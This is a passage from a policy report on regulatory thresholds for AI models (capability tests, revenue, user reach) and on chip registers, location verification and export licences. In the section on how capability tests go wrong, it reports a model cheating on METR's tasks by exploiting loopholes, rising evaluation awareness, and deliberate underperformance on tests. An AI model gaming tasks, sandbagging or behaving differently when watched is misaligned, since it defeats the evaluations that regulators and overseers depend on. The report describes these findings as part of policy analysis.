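A capability test comes closest to measuring what the law is about. It measures a model's skill regardless of whether that skill came from a huge training run, better data or distillation. An outsider with access to the model can also repeat the test, whereas confirming a compute total may require records from whoever runs the chips.

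The AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models needs a procedure, and Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose one in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. The regulator picks a reference model that only just counts as advanced, and any model that scores at least as high also counts. To get a single score, they ran four tests on 33 models and used a statistical method to find the weighted sum that best separates the models. Each test result is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the weights are 3.27 for GPQA Diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH Level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. The score is the weighted sum minus 5.25.

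HumanEval is a programming test, and the other three appeared in the earlier comparisons of compute and capability. GPT-4o, the reference model in this example, scored 0.99. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52, so it falls below the capability bar even though its training compute was almost four times the European threshold.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in stages to keep costs down. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. They also suggest avoiding any test that costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days.

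Leaving out any one of the four tests hardly changed the ranking. However, it is still uncertain whether models close to the threshold belong above or below it. Mistral Large missed it by 0.05, and scoring slightly more than two percentage points higher on the mathematics test would have closed the gap.

In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model belongs in the Act's lower category, general-purpose AI. The Commission currently judges this partly by whether training took more than 10^23 FLOP. From a list of 14 mental abilities, Burden and colleagues chose four that a general-purpose model should have: finding relevant information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

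The method grades each test question by how much it demands of each of four abilities. A model's level in an ability is the difficulty at which it answers half the questions correctly. When examiners measure one ability, they set aside questions that demand more of another, so that weak arithmetic doesn't count as weak reading. The overall result is the average of the four levels.

| Model | Average ability |
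|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 |
| 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 4.13 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 |

The small distilled model beat one with almost 30 times as many parameters, the kind of case a compute threshold gets wrong. The table also shows that the classification depends heavily on the cutoff. At 4.0, which Burden and colleagues discuss as an intermediate setting, GPT-4o would narrowly fail to count as general-purpose. At 3.5, a distilled model with only 7 billion parameters would pass.

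One proposal is to anchor a test's difficulty scale to people, so that about one person in 10,000 could solve a level-4 question. Checking the hardest levels directly would take an impractical number of volunteers, since a one-in-100,000 question needs around 100,000 of them. The proposed alternative is to extrapolate from easier questions.

### How capability tests go wrong

In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, came third from bottom, while DeepSeek's older V3 model came fifth. R1 kept reaching its token limit before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues noticed the fault and present the table only as a demonstration. A regulator applying the same procedure to an unfamiliar model might miss such a fault and exempt the model.

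An error can also come from the scoring rule. METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, by breaking rules or exploiting loopholes. R&D World gives the results under three ways of scoring those attempts:

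| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (plausible range 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. If a law placed stricter duties on models with a time horizon above 40 hours (one working week), this model would be exempt under METR's usual rule but covered under the other two rules. The usual rule also has a drawback for regulators, because a model that finds a loophole may have been able to solve the task honestly, and finding loopholes is itself a worrying skill.

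As a condition of METR's access, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post, because METR had received sensitive information. If outside testers' results determined a company's legal duties, the testers would need the right to publish without the company's approval.

Another source of error is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. A model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously than it would in ordinary use or answer badly on purpose. This affects tests of harmful behaviour most. On a mathematics test, awareness can lower a score but can't give the model an answer it can't work out. The experimental run shows that the problem can grow during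 training, but not how common it is among released models.

Developers can also make a model underperform on tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, because companies use the same scores in advertising. That deterrent is weak for a model that a company uses only internally, because the company doesn't need its scores to attract customers. Hobbhahn and colleagues would also let the regulator's result replace the developer's if the regulator got substantially better performance with the same methods.

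General tests can miss a specific danger. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, points out that a model with middling general scores might still help with a cyberattack. He proposes a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage.

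To limit costs, Vanschoren would reserve the most demanding safety tests for models that pass a general capability screen or that companies intend for high-risk uses. This brings back part of the problem he describes, because a model with weak general skills and one dangerous speciality could fail the screen and miss the tests designed to find that speciality, unless its developer declared a high-risk use.

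Tests also go out of date. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a test once the three best models come within one percentage point of its maximum score, and they thought the programming test might already have become too easy by May 2025. They recommend reviewing the tests and the reference model every six months. They used GPT-4o as the reference in February 2025, but by July, less than six months later, they considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic.

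Tests also come only after training. According to the preamble to the EU AI Act, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities only once it is on the market.

### Regulating the company

A company-based rule applies to the developer as a whole. Many safety measures belong at that level, since a company has one security department, one procedure for reporting incidents and one set of protections for whistleblowers. Such a rule also avoids deciding where one model ends and the next begins, which is difficult when a company trains continuously. It would have covered OpenAI equally for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, even though GPT-5, the better model, probably took less compute.

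Regulators in other fields also use company size to decide how closely to supervise. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the Federal Reserve, which supervises US banks more closely if they have at least $250 billion in assets. A company knows its revenue before it trains a model, and auditors already check the figure.

Revenue mainly shows whether a company can afford to comply. Research spending is a better indicator of whether it is likely to produce an advanced model, because a laboratory can spend billions before it earns much. Research spending also covers experiments, which are left out when only the compute for the final training run is counted. But accountants would need rules for dividing spending on salaries and chips between AI research and everything else, and a company near the spending threshold would have a reason to label research as product development.

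California's SB 53 uses revenue to narrow a compute threshold. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Illinois SB 315 also has a revenue test.

Bommasani and colleagues object to thresholds based only on general company characteristics. They cite DeepSeek as evidence that a small company can build a highly influential model, and note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can also look small by measures such as number of staff. The same thresholds would include very large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI.

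Lawmakers can deal with the second problem by adding a condition specific to AI, as California did, so that a supermarket chain with billions in revenue is not covered. The reply to the concern about small developers is that the biggest spenders usually reach a new capability first. Watching them warns a regulator of what smaller companies will be able to do later with published methods or distillation. As with compute thresholds, this is more useful for detecting new dangers than for controlling their spread, and it fails if a small company finds a much better method on its own.

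SB 53 partly covers that last case. Its reporting duties apply to developers above 10^26 operations regardless of revenue, but not to a developer that stays below that threshold by using a better method.

### Regulating by the cost of a model

A rule can also count the money spent on a single model. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. That sum buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, based on Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the same threshold would allow about 5.7 × 10^26 operations after 4.2 years.

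As compute gets cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold corresponds to more FLOP without any new law, while the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls. A dollar threshold therefore suits a rule meant to exempt small developers, but not one meant to mark a fixed level of danger. Costs are also harder to compare than operations, because a company that owns its chips and one that rents them could report different costs for identical training runs.

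### Counting users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes people who type a question into a chatbot but not people who only read an article that a chatbot wrote. If those readers counted, nearly every internet user would fall within the reach of every major model.

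Röttger and colleagues propose that anyone who offers access to a model report the number of users to the regulator each month. A website would count registered users, or internet addresses if people can use it without registering. A company that lets other firms' software call the model would count its account holders. The regulator would then add up the reports for each model. The minimum for reporting would probably be in the thousands of users per provider, which they expect to cover hundreds of providers. The total at which reach becomes relevant to a model's systemic risk would be much higher, probably in the millions.

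The paper rejects easier sources of data. Downloads and social media mentions measure popularity, and a developer can inflate them. Surveys don't work because most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

The reported counts also have errors. If an account holder runs an app with a million users, the total will include those users only if the app's operator reports too. Somebody who uses the same model through two services is counted twice. Röttger and colleagues leave out people who run a model on their own computer, so the count would understate the use of open models. Because users are counted separately for each model version, a provider could keep every version below the limit by spreading its users over several.

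Reach indicates how far a model's ordinary faults can spread. A chatbot that slants its answers on a political question has little effect in one conversation but may shift public opinion over millions of them, even if the model isn't advanced. Röttger and colleagues think reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that its harms are almost certainly happening already. Reach is a much weaker proxy for the risk that a model will help someone design a weapon, because a single capable user may be enough.

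The AI Act nevertheless treats reach as a route to the same legal category. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and must weigh this when deciding whether to designate the model. Some duties that follow designation, such as preventing the model's theft, would do little about biased answers, for example on an election. A threshold based on reach would work better if it led to checks for bias and misinformation.

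### Combining the signals

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, partly because it doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model. If lawmakers use it at all, Bommasani and colleagues think it works best as an easy first filter, much as Heim and Koessler do. They also want regulators to be able to replace the measure as well as change the threshold. Their warning about self-assessment applies to every measure in this section. An earlier New York law on AI let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and it may have failed to have its intended effect because so many decided they were not.

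A hypothetical rule could combine three thresholds, each triggering its own duties regardless of the others. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would require notification and testing. A model that matched GPT-4o on the scale used by Burden and colleagues would require better security and tests for dangerous capabilities. A model with more than 5 million monthly users in the EU would require bias checks and monitoring after release.

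The table applies this rule to three models. The ability scores are real, while the user numbers are assumptions. The compute figures for the two smaller models are based on an assumed 15 trillion training tokens.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Distilled 14B model | Llama 3.2 11B in a popular app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 | about 1.3 × 10^24 | about 1 × 10^24 |
| Ability (GPT-4o = 3.90) | 3.73 | 4.13 | 2.63 |
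| Monthly EU users | 100,000 | 100,000 | 20 million |
| Compute threshold alone | Full duties | No duties | No duties |
| Combined rule | Notification and testing, then release from further duties | Dangerous-capability tests and security | Bias checks and monitoring |

The first model is huge but weak for its size. Compute identifies it before training, and capability tests then clear it. Only a capability test identifies the distilled model. The third model is ordinary but matters because so many people use it, so it gets duties suited to the risks of wide use.

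These results depend on whether a model must meet all of the rule's conditions or only one. If it had to meet all of them, the rule would impose no duties on any of the three. SB 53 requires a safety framework only when both its compute and revenue conditions are met, which spares small companies but makes the law more likely to miss a dangerous model. A rule that any one condition can trigger misses fewer dangerous models but gives the regulator more harmless ones to examine.

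The distilled model also goes unnoticed unless somebody tests it. A regulator could require a cheap general screen for every model above the Commission's indicator of 10^23 FLOP. At no more than $1,000 per test, four tests on each of 1,000 models would cost at most $4 million. That is affordable, although specialised tests for dangerous skills cost more. But the screen would take place after training, so if the developer publishes the model as soon as it is finished, a requirement for better security would come too late.

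## Chip registers and location checks: designs, tests and enforcement cases

A capability test requires a finished model, but chips exist long before anyone trains a model on them. A chip register would record who should have which chips, and location checks would test whether the chips are in or near the places where their holders say they are.

### The life of a register entry

The register in the Asterisk essay relies on the unique numbers on advanced chips, but an inspector has to open the server to read a printed number. A secret cryptographic key inside the chip is more useful because the chip can sign a message with it, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm over a network which chip replied. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, James Petrie of the non-profit Future of Life Institute says Nvidia's documentation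 shows that its processors contain such a key.

The chip's designer makes the first entry at sale, recording each chip's number with the buyer's name and the delivery address. Chips often pass through a server maker and a distributor before they reach a data centre, so the register needs an update at every transfer. If sellers and buyers both have to report, the regulator can compare their accounts. For example, if a distributor in Malaysia reports passing on 10,000 chips and the buyer confirms only 9,000, the regulator knows which 1,000 chips to ask about.

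Auditors then compare the register's entries with the chips themselves. A chip's last entry is made when its owner reports that it has failed or been sent for scrap. The regulator then needs the chip back, or evidence of its destruction, because otherwise an owner could report a working chip as failed or scrapped.

With a complete register, a regulator can identify who is responsible for each chip. If an H100 turns up in a country where it should not be, the regulator can use its number to find the last declared owner. The register does not show what a chip is being used for or whether its owner has rented it to somebody else. Chips sold before the register opened would also be missing until their owners enrolled them.

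### Auditing a sample

Auditors don't have to look at every chip. They can draw numbers from the register at random and ask to see those chips. Their chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − missing share)^(sample size)

If 5% of the listed chips are missing and auditors check a random sample of 59, the chance that they find at least one missing is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. This hardly changes whether the register lists ten thousand chips or ten million. Detecting a smaller missing share requires a larger sample, as this table shows for a register of 100,000 chips.

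| Missing chips | Share of the register | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 59 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| 750 | 0.75% | about 400 |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

The third row uses the 750 H100s that the US licence limit allows. A sample of 59 would reveal that many missing chips only about 36% of the time, so the auditors have to decide in advance how large a missing cluster would worry them.

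The arithmetic also assumes that auditors can reach any chip they draw. Fifty-nine random chips could be in dozens of buildings across several countries. Visiting a few whole sites is cheaper but gives much weaker evidence. If 20 sites should each hold 5,000 chips and one is empty, 5% of the chips are missing. Auditors who count every chip at five randomly chosen sites have only a 25% chance of including the empty one, even though they may count 25,000 chips.

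Honest mistakes cause false alarms. If owners are late in reporting repairs and moves for 2% of their chips, a sample of 59 chips will contain at least one discrepancy about 70% of the time, even when nobody has smuggled anything. One discrepancy is a reason to ask questions, and the regulator needs a rule for how many unexplained discrepancies justify a full count.

### Timing a signed reply

A remote check can cover far more chips than auditors can visit. The usual proposal is to measure the delay on a network connection rather than use GPS, whose signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and the location-check vendor GeoComply, calls this latency-based or "ping-based" verification.

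A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second, and the measured time includes the journey in both directions:

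greatest possible distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

No signal travels faster than light, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre moves at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the limit falls to about 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre all the way.

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gave Transformer the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 km from Shenzhen in southern China. A signal from a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 17 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and return, or 25 through fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules Shenzhen out.

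A slow reply is much harder to interpret, because cable detours, network congestion and the time the chip needs to sign all make the chip seem farther away. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the estimated fibre distance. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur takes 30 milliseconds to answer, the test does not confirm its location, but the chip may not have moved.

The method is also weaker near borders. If a data centre is 100 km from a restricted country and has a landmark server beside it, the reply must arrive within 0.67 milliseconds, including signing time, to show that the chip is not across the border. More servers in other directions help, because the chip must be within the permitted distance of each one. For sites very close to a border, inspections may still be the only good evidence.

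Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes an engineer who describes another kind of check, in which systems in the same installation regularly contact one another. This shows that the machines are still together, but not where they are. If an inspector had already confirmed their location, the check would give some assurance between visits, because moving one machine unnoticed would require moving all its neighbours too.

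### Combining the register with location checks

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers delay-based checks the most promising approach and recommends combining them with a central register. A location check covers only the chips that respond, and the register shows how many should respond. If 9,800 of 10,000 registered chips respond from the right area, the regulator can investigate the other 200.

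Some of those 200 chips will be broken, and others will be in storage. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that delay checks provide little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. This gap matters because investigators have found that smuggling typically happens in transit on established trade routes. The regulator could detect a diverted chip only by its failure to come online, and would have to know when it was due online. IAPS suggests using delay checks first and following up anomalies with a video call or a visit. A video call is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, for example with AI-generated footage.

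The cost estimates are low but hard to reconcile. IAPS thinks a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But Transformer also attributes to IAPS an estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The lower figure is plausible only if the scheme relies mostly on existing servers. One demonstration used ordinary Google Cloud servers. Even the higher figure is small compared with the value of the chips in a single large smuggling case.

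### Demonstrations and Nvidia's software

Supporters of location checks rely heavily on demonstrations with Nvidia's H100 chip. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, cites them to argue that location checks should be standard practice, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, points to working prototypes on the same chip. These demonstrations show that an existing chip can send a signed reply that a server can time.

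A regulator also needs to know how often a chip that is where its owner says it is replies too slowly, and how results change on congested networks or across thousands of chips. Transformer's account of the H100 demonstration gives no such error rate, and no measurements from a large deployment have been found. The 1,000 km figure for a 10-millisecond reply is therefore a calculated bound rather than a measured accuracy.

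Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet tracks the location of its in-house AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet controls both the chips and the buildings, so this is much easier than checking the location of a customer's chips abroad.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers use to monitor the performance of their chips in different data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the tool. The tool would verify which chips they have and where the chips are, for audits by the US Department of Commerce. According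 to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News. By Epoch AI's estimate, 100,000 would be about 1.5% of the Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by October 2025, and a smaller share of today's stock. Coverage will grow if Nvidia enforces the new requirement, but a requirement for established cloud companies will do less to stop buyers who never intend to open a data centre in the approved country.

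### Smuggling cases

Transformer lists a good deal of evidence that AI chips have been diverted, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was none. The New York Times found vendors in a Shenzhen market openly selling H100s. Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips on their way to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Financial Times traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that reached China in three months through South-East Asian ports. Grunewald says shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 and usually go through a company in a third country that imports the chips legally, sends them on and then disappears.

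A register alone would be of limited use if the last declared owner were a company that no longer exists, because investigators would have nobody to question. Regular location checks could alert them sooner, when the chips failed to respond from the country where the company said it would install them.

In the largest known case, a US indictment in March 2026 accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A headline in Wccftech's *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China* puts the value at $2.5 billion. Assuming $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 62,500 chips, or more than 80 clusters of 750. The indictment is only an accusation, but it concerns a supply-chain insider whose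 company would have supplied entries to a register. Reports from both buyer and seller on each sale, and independent audits, matter most in such a case.

A second case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Commerce agents investigated it for months on suspicion of smuggling. According to the New York Times, Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the department, and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and Megaspeed says it complies with export law. On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive US goods. The episode suggests that better records of chip locations would not be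 enough unless officials acted on them.

Location checks on Nvidia's chips would not have helped in every case. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the manufacturer TSMC through front companies that hid who was ordering them. A register that began at manufacture might have exposed the deception if someone had checked who was behind each customer.

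In October 2026 Nvidia said the diversion that authorities and journalists had found was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The known cases can't show how much diversion there is, because they include only the shipments that somebody noticed. An audited register would at least provide an estimate of how many exported chips are unaccounted for.

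### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. A week later, eight House members from both parties introduced a version that would require chip companies to include technology that verifies a chip's location before export, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. Companies would have 180 days after the bill became law to comply. In July, the White House also called in its AI Action Plan for the government to explore location verification. By then the House sponsors had made their bill more flexible, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed on-site audits and company certifications alongside ping-based checks.

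The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports a 42–0 vote, although Bloomberg Government describes a voice vote. Chairman Brian Mast said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military.

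Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 28 June, the House sponsor, Huizenga, offered a chip security text for the House version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reposted by the office of Senator Banks, a sponsor of a related bill, said that the Senate version would include the Act. By November, the Senate version included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

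Eastland reported for Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed in early December 2026 to include the Act in the final defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales and a third bill on chipmaking equipment. She wrote that he was the last leader whose agreement was needed and that the three bills had changed minimally. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text, so the Act's exact terms remained uncertain. Eastland describes the Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the text that Huizenga offered in June.

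### What the June text accepts

Huizenga's text would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export or transfer abroad. It accepts several kinds.

| Accepted mechanism | Evidence it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | The chips were present on the day of the visit | No information between visits |
| Periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable | The company has accounted for all its chips | Depends on the company's honesty and control |
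| Ping-based checks through a trusted landmark server | The chip is within a calculated distance | Needs a connection and trustworthy software |
| Other mechanisms or combinations | Depends on the design | Commerce must judge whether they give "significant confidence" |

To use the attestation route, a company must keep continuous and secure control of the chips, operate them itself, supervise repairs and manage their disposal. This would suit a large American cloud company with data centres abroad, but not a distributor that resells them.

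MIT Technology Review, as summarised by Infobae, judges ping-based checks the hardest to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September 2026 that they were also the cheapest. However, the Act does not guarantee their use, since the Commerce Department may set different mechanisms for different regions and companies. Depending on what the department decides, the Act could produce a network of automatic checks or mainly signed statements.

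Commerce would have 210 days to assess the possible mechanisms and a year from enactment to issue its final rule. The rule could require companies to report any chip that still fails to confirm its location after a reasonable time for repairs. Commerce would then review the mechanisms within two years and annually for three years after that, including how much it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. This cost estimate would be valuable because demonstrations with cooperative owners cannot provide it.

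The text would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a register of covered chips, with each one's location and current user. The department could require designers, sellers and shippers to supply this information. The section does not apply to chips in the United States. Such a register could help trace smuggled exports, but it could not show how much computing power exists in the world or in any country that makes its own chips.

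The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which could disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. It also does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware for location checks. A check could reveal that a chip had moved, but the chip would keep working. Commerce could waive the requirements altogether if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

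The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require ten additional officials and cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The officials would write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress, but their listed duties do not include inspecting data centres. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents it as an advantage that companies, rather than the government, would have to prove where their chips are. Someone would still have to investigate failures. If 2% of 100,000 chips failed to respond to a location check in a given month, each of the ten officials would have 200 chips to investigate.

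### Feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the bill. In July 2025 it and other trade groups, including TechNet, asked the House committee for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Huizenga's text partly addresses the objection by requiring an assessment, with industry participation, before Commerce writes the rule.

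Part of the disagreement is about time. Major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, whereas IAPS estimates that a software update could be ready in as little as six months. The June text does not call for hardware changes, so the software estimate is the relevant one.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". It also objects that the trade groups want the technology proven at global scale before a law requires it, although few companies will deploy it at that scale without a law. The objection is fair, but a trial with several thousand chips in a few countries would produce the missing error rates without a law or global deployment.

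Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could carry out the measures. He described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". This is weak evidence on its own, since Foster wants the bill to pass, says Nvidia never put anything in writing, and got no confirmation from the company. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas customers to use software that reports location, which makes it hard to argue that such software is infeasible for customers who cooperate.

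It is still unclear whether location verification works against customers who do not cooperate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls geolocation technologies brittle and untested at scale. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that software checks are less robust than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter large projects, because a smuggler would have to falsify the location of many thousands of chips. Deliberate evasion makes all of these checks less reliable, and a regulator should give more weight to a good reply from a chip if an auditor has recently examined its hardware and software.

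### Privacy and trust

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law also fears that a mandatory security mechanism would give attackers a new way into the chips. It compares the proposal with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with a deliberate weakness that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Only one commercial phone ever used it. Supporters answer that a delay check needs no backdoor. The chip signs a short message, which lets the server identify the chip and estimate its distance without access to the data it is processing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that chips already send out extensive information about temperature and power consumption.

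This answers the comparison with Clipper better than it answers the wider privacy concern. A delay check protects the customer's privacy partly because it is imprecise. A government record of each chip's location and current user would reveal much more, and spies and thieves would have good reason to want it. For data centres with no outside connection, supporters suggest periodic audits, which avoid the network risk but require the owner to let auditors in.

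Overseas customers also have to trust the seller. The bill appears to have contributed to Chinese officials' questions about the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, and Nvidia denied that the chips contained kill switches or backdoors. The company is concerned that foreign buyers will not distinguish between a location check and a remote control, and will turn to suppliers such as Huawei. Transformer noted at the time that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale, so most buyers had no equal alternative. That may change, and buyers who fear future American restrictions may accept a weaker chip.

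The U.S. House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggested that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to more partner countries. The June text only asks the Commerce Department to make recommendations on this. A data-centre owner in Malaysia would therefore accept the checks at once, while any easier access to chips would depend on a later decision in Washington.

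Even a perfect location check does not show who is using a chip. Until Commerce restricted the practice in November 2026, Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Those chips would have passed every location check as long as they stayed in the buildings their owners had declared.

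## Licences for chips and computing: rules in force and proposed

A licence can cover more than a location check, because the authority that grants it can set conditions on who uses a chip as well as where the chip is. A licence requirement also changes what an inspector has to prove. When a chip is missing from a register, someone still has to find out what happened to it. But if a data centre needs a licence to supply a certain amount of computing, supplying that amount without one is a violation, even if the customer uses it only for weather forecasting.

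Governments could license four different activities.

| Activity | Who applies | What the authority counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting chips | Seller | Speed and number of chips | In force in the United States |
| Renting out computing | Chip supplier or data centre | Computing power available to the customer | In force in the United States since November 2026 |
| Training a large model | Developer | Total FLOP | Proposed |
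| Operating as a developer | Company | Safety procedures and record | Proposed |

The European AI Act and the American state laws come close to licensing training, but a developer that crosses their thresholds only has to notify, publish or report, and does not have to wait for permission.

### Conditions on chip sales

Unlike a register entry, an export licence can carry conditions. The January 2026 rule on sales to China, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covers Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, an applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. The rule also caps the volume sold to China at 50% of American sales and requires applicants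 to list remote users in certain countries. BIS therefore receives the applicant's account of who will use the chips remotely, as well as who will own them.

The conditions can also be political. In July 2026 BIS allowed the United Arab Emirates government and certain companies there to receive advanced chips without a licence, citing the country's military partnership with the United States and its promise to prevent diversion. Licence requirements can therefore depend on how far the authority trusts the recipient as well as on how much computing power the recipient gets.

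The AI Overwatch Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would let Congress review and block licences to export advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with major arms sales. The bill is part of the defence-bill agreement that Eastland reported, so its final terms are as uncertain as those of the Chip Security Act.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, an earlier American rule, covered models as well as chips. It required a licence to export the weights (the learned parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). It also let each recipient import a limited amount of computing power each year without a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the allowance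 as 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s. A buyer could therefore have imported about 5,100 H100s over three years without a licence.

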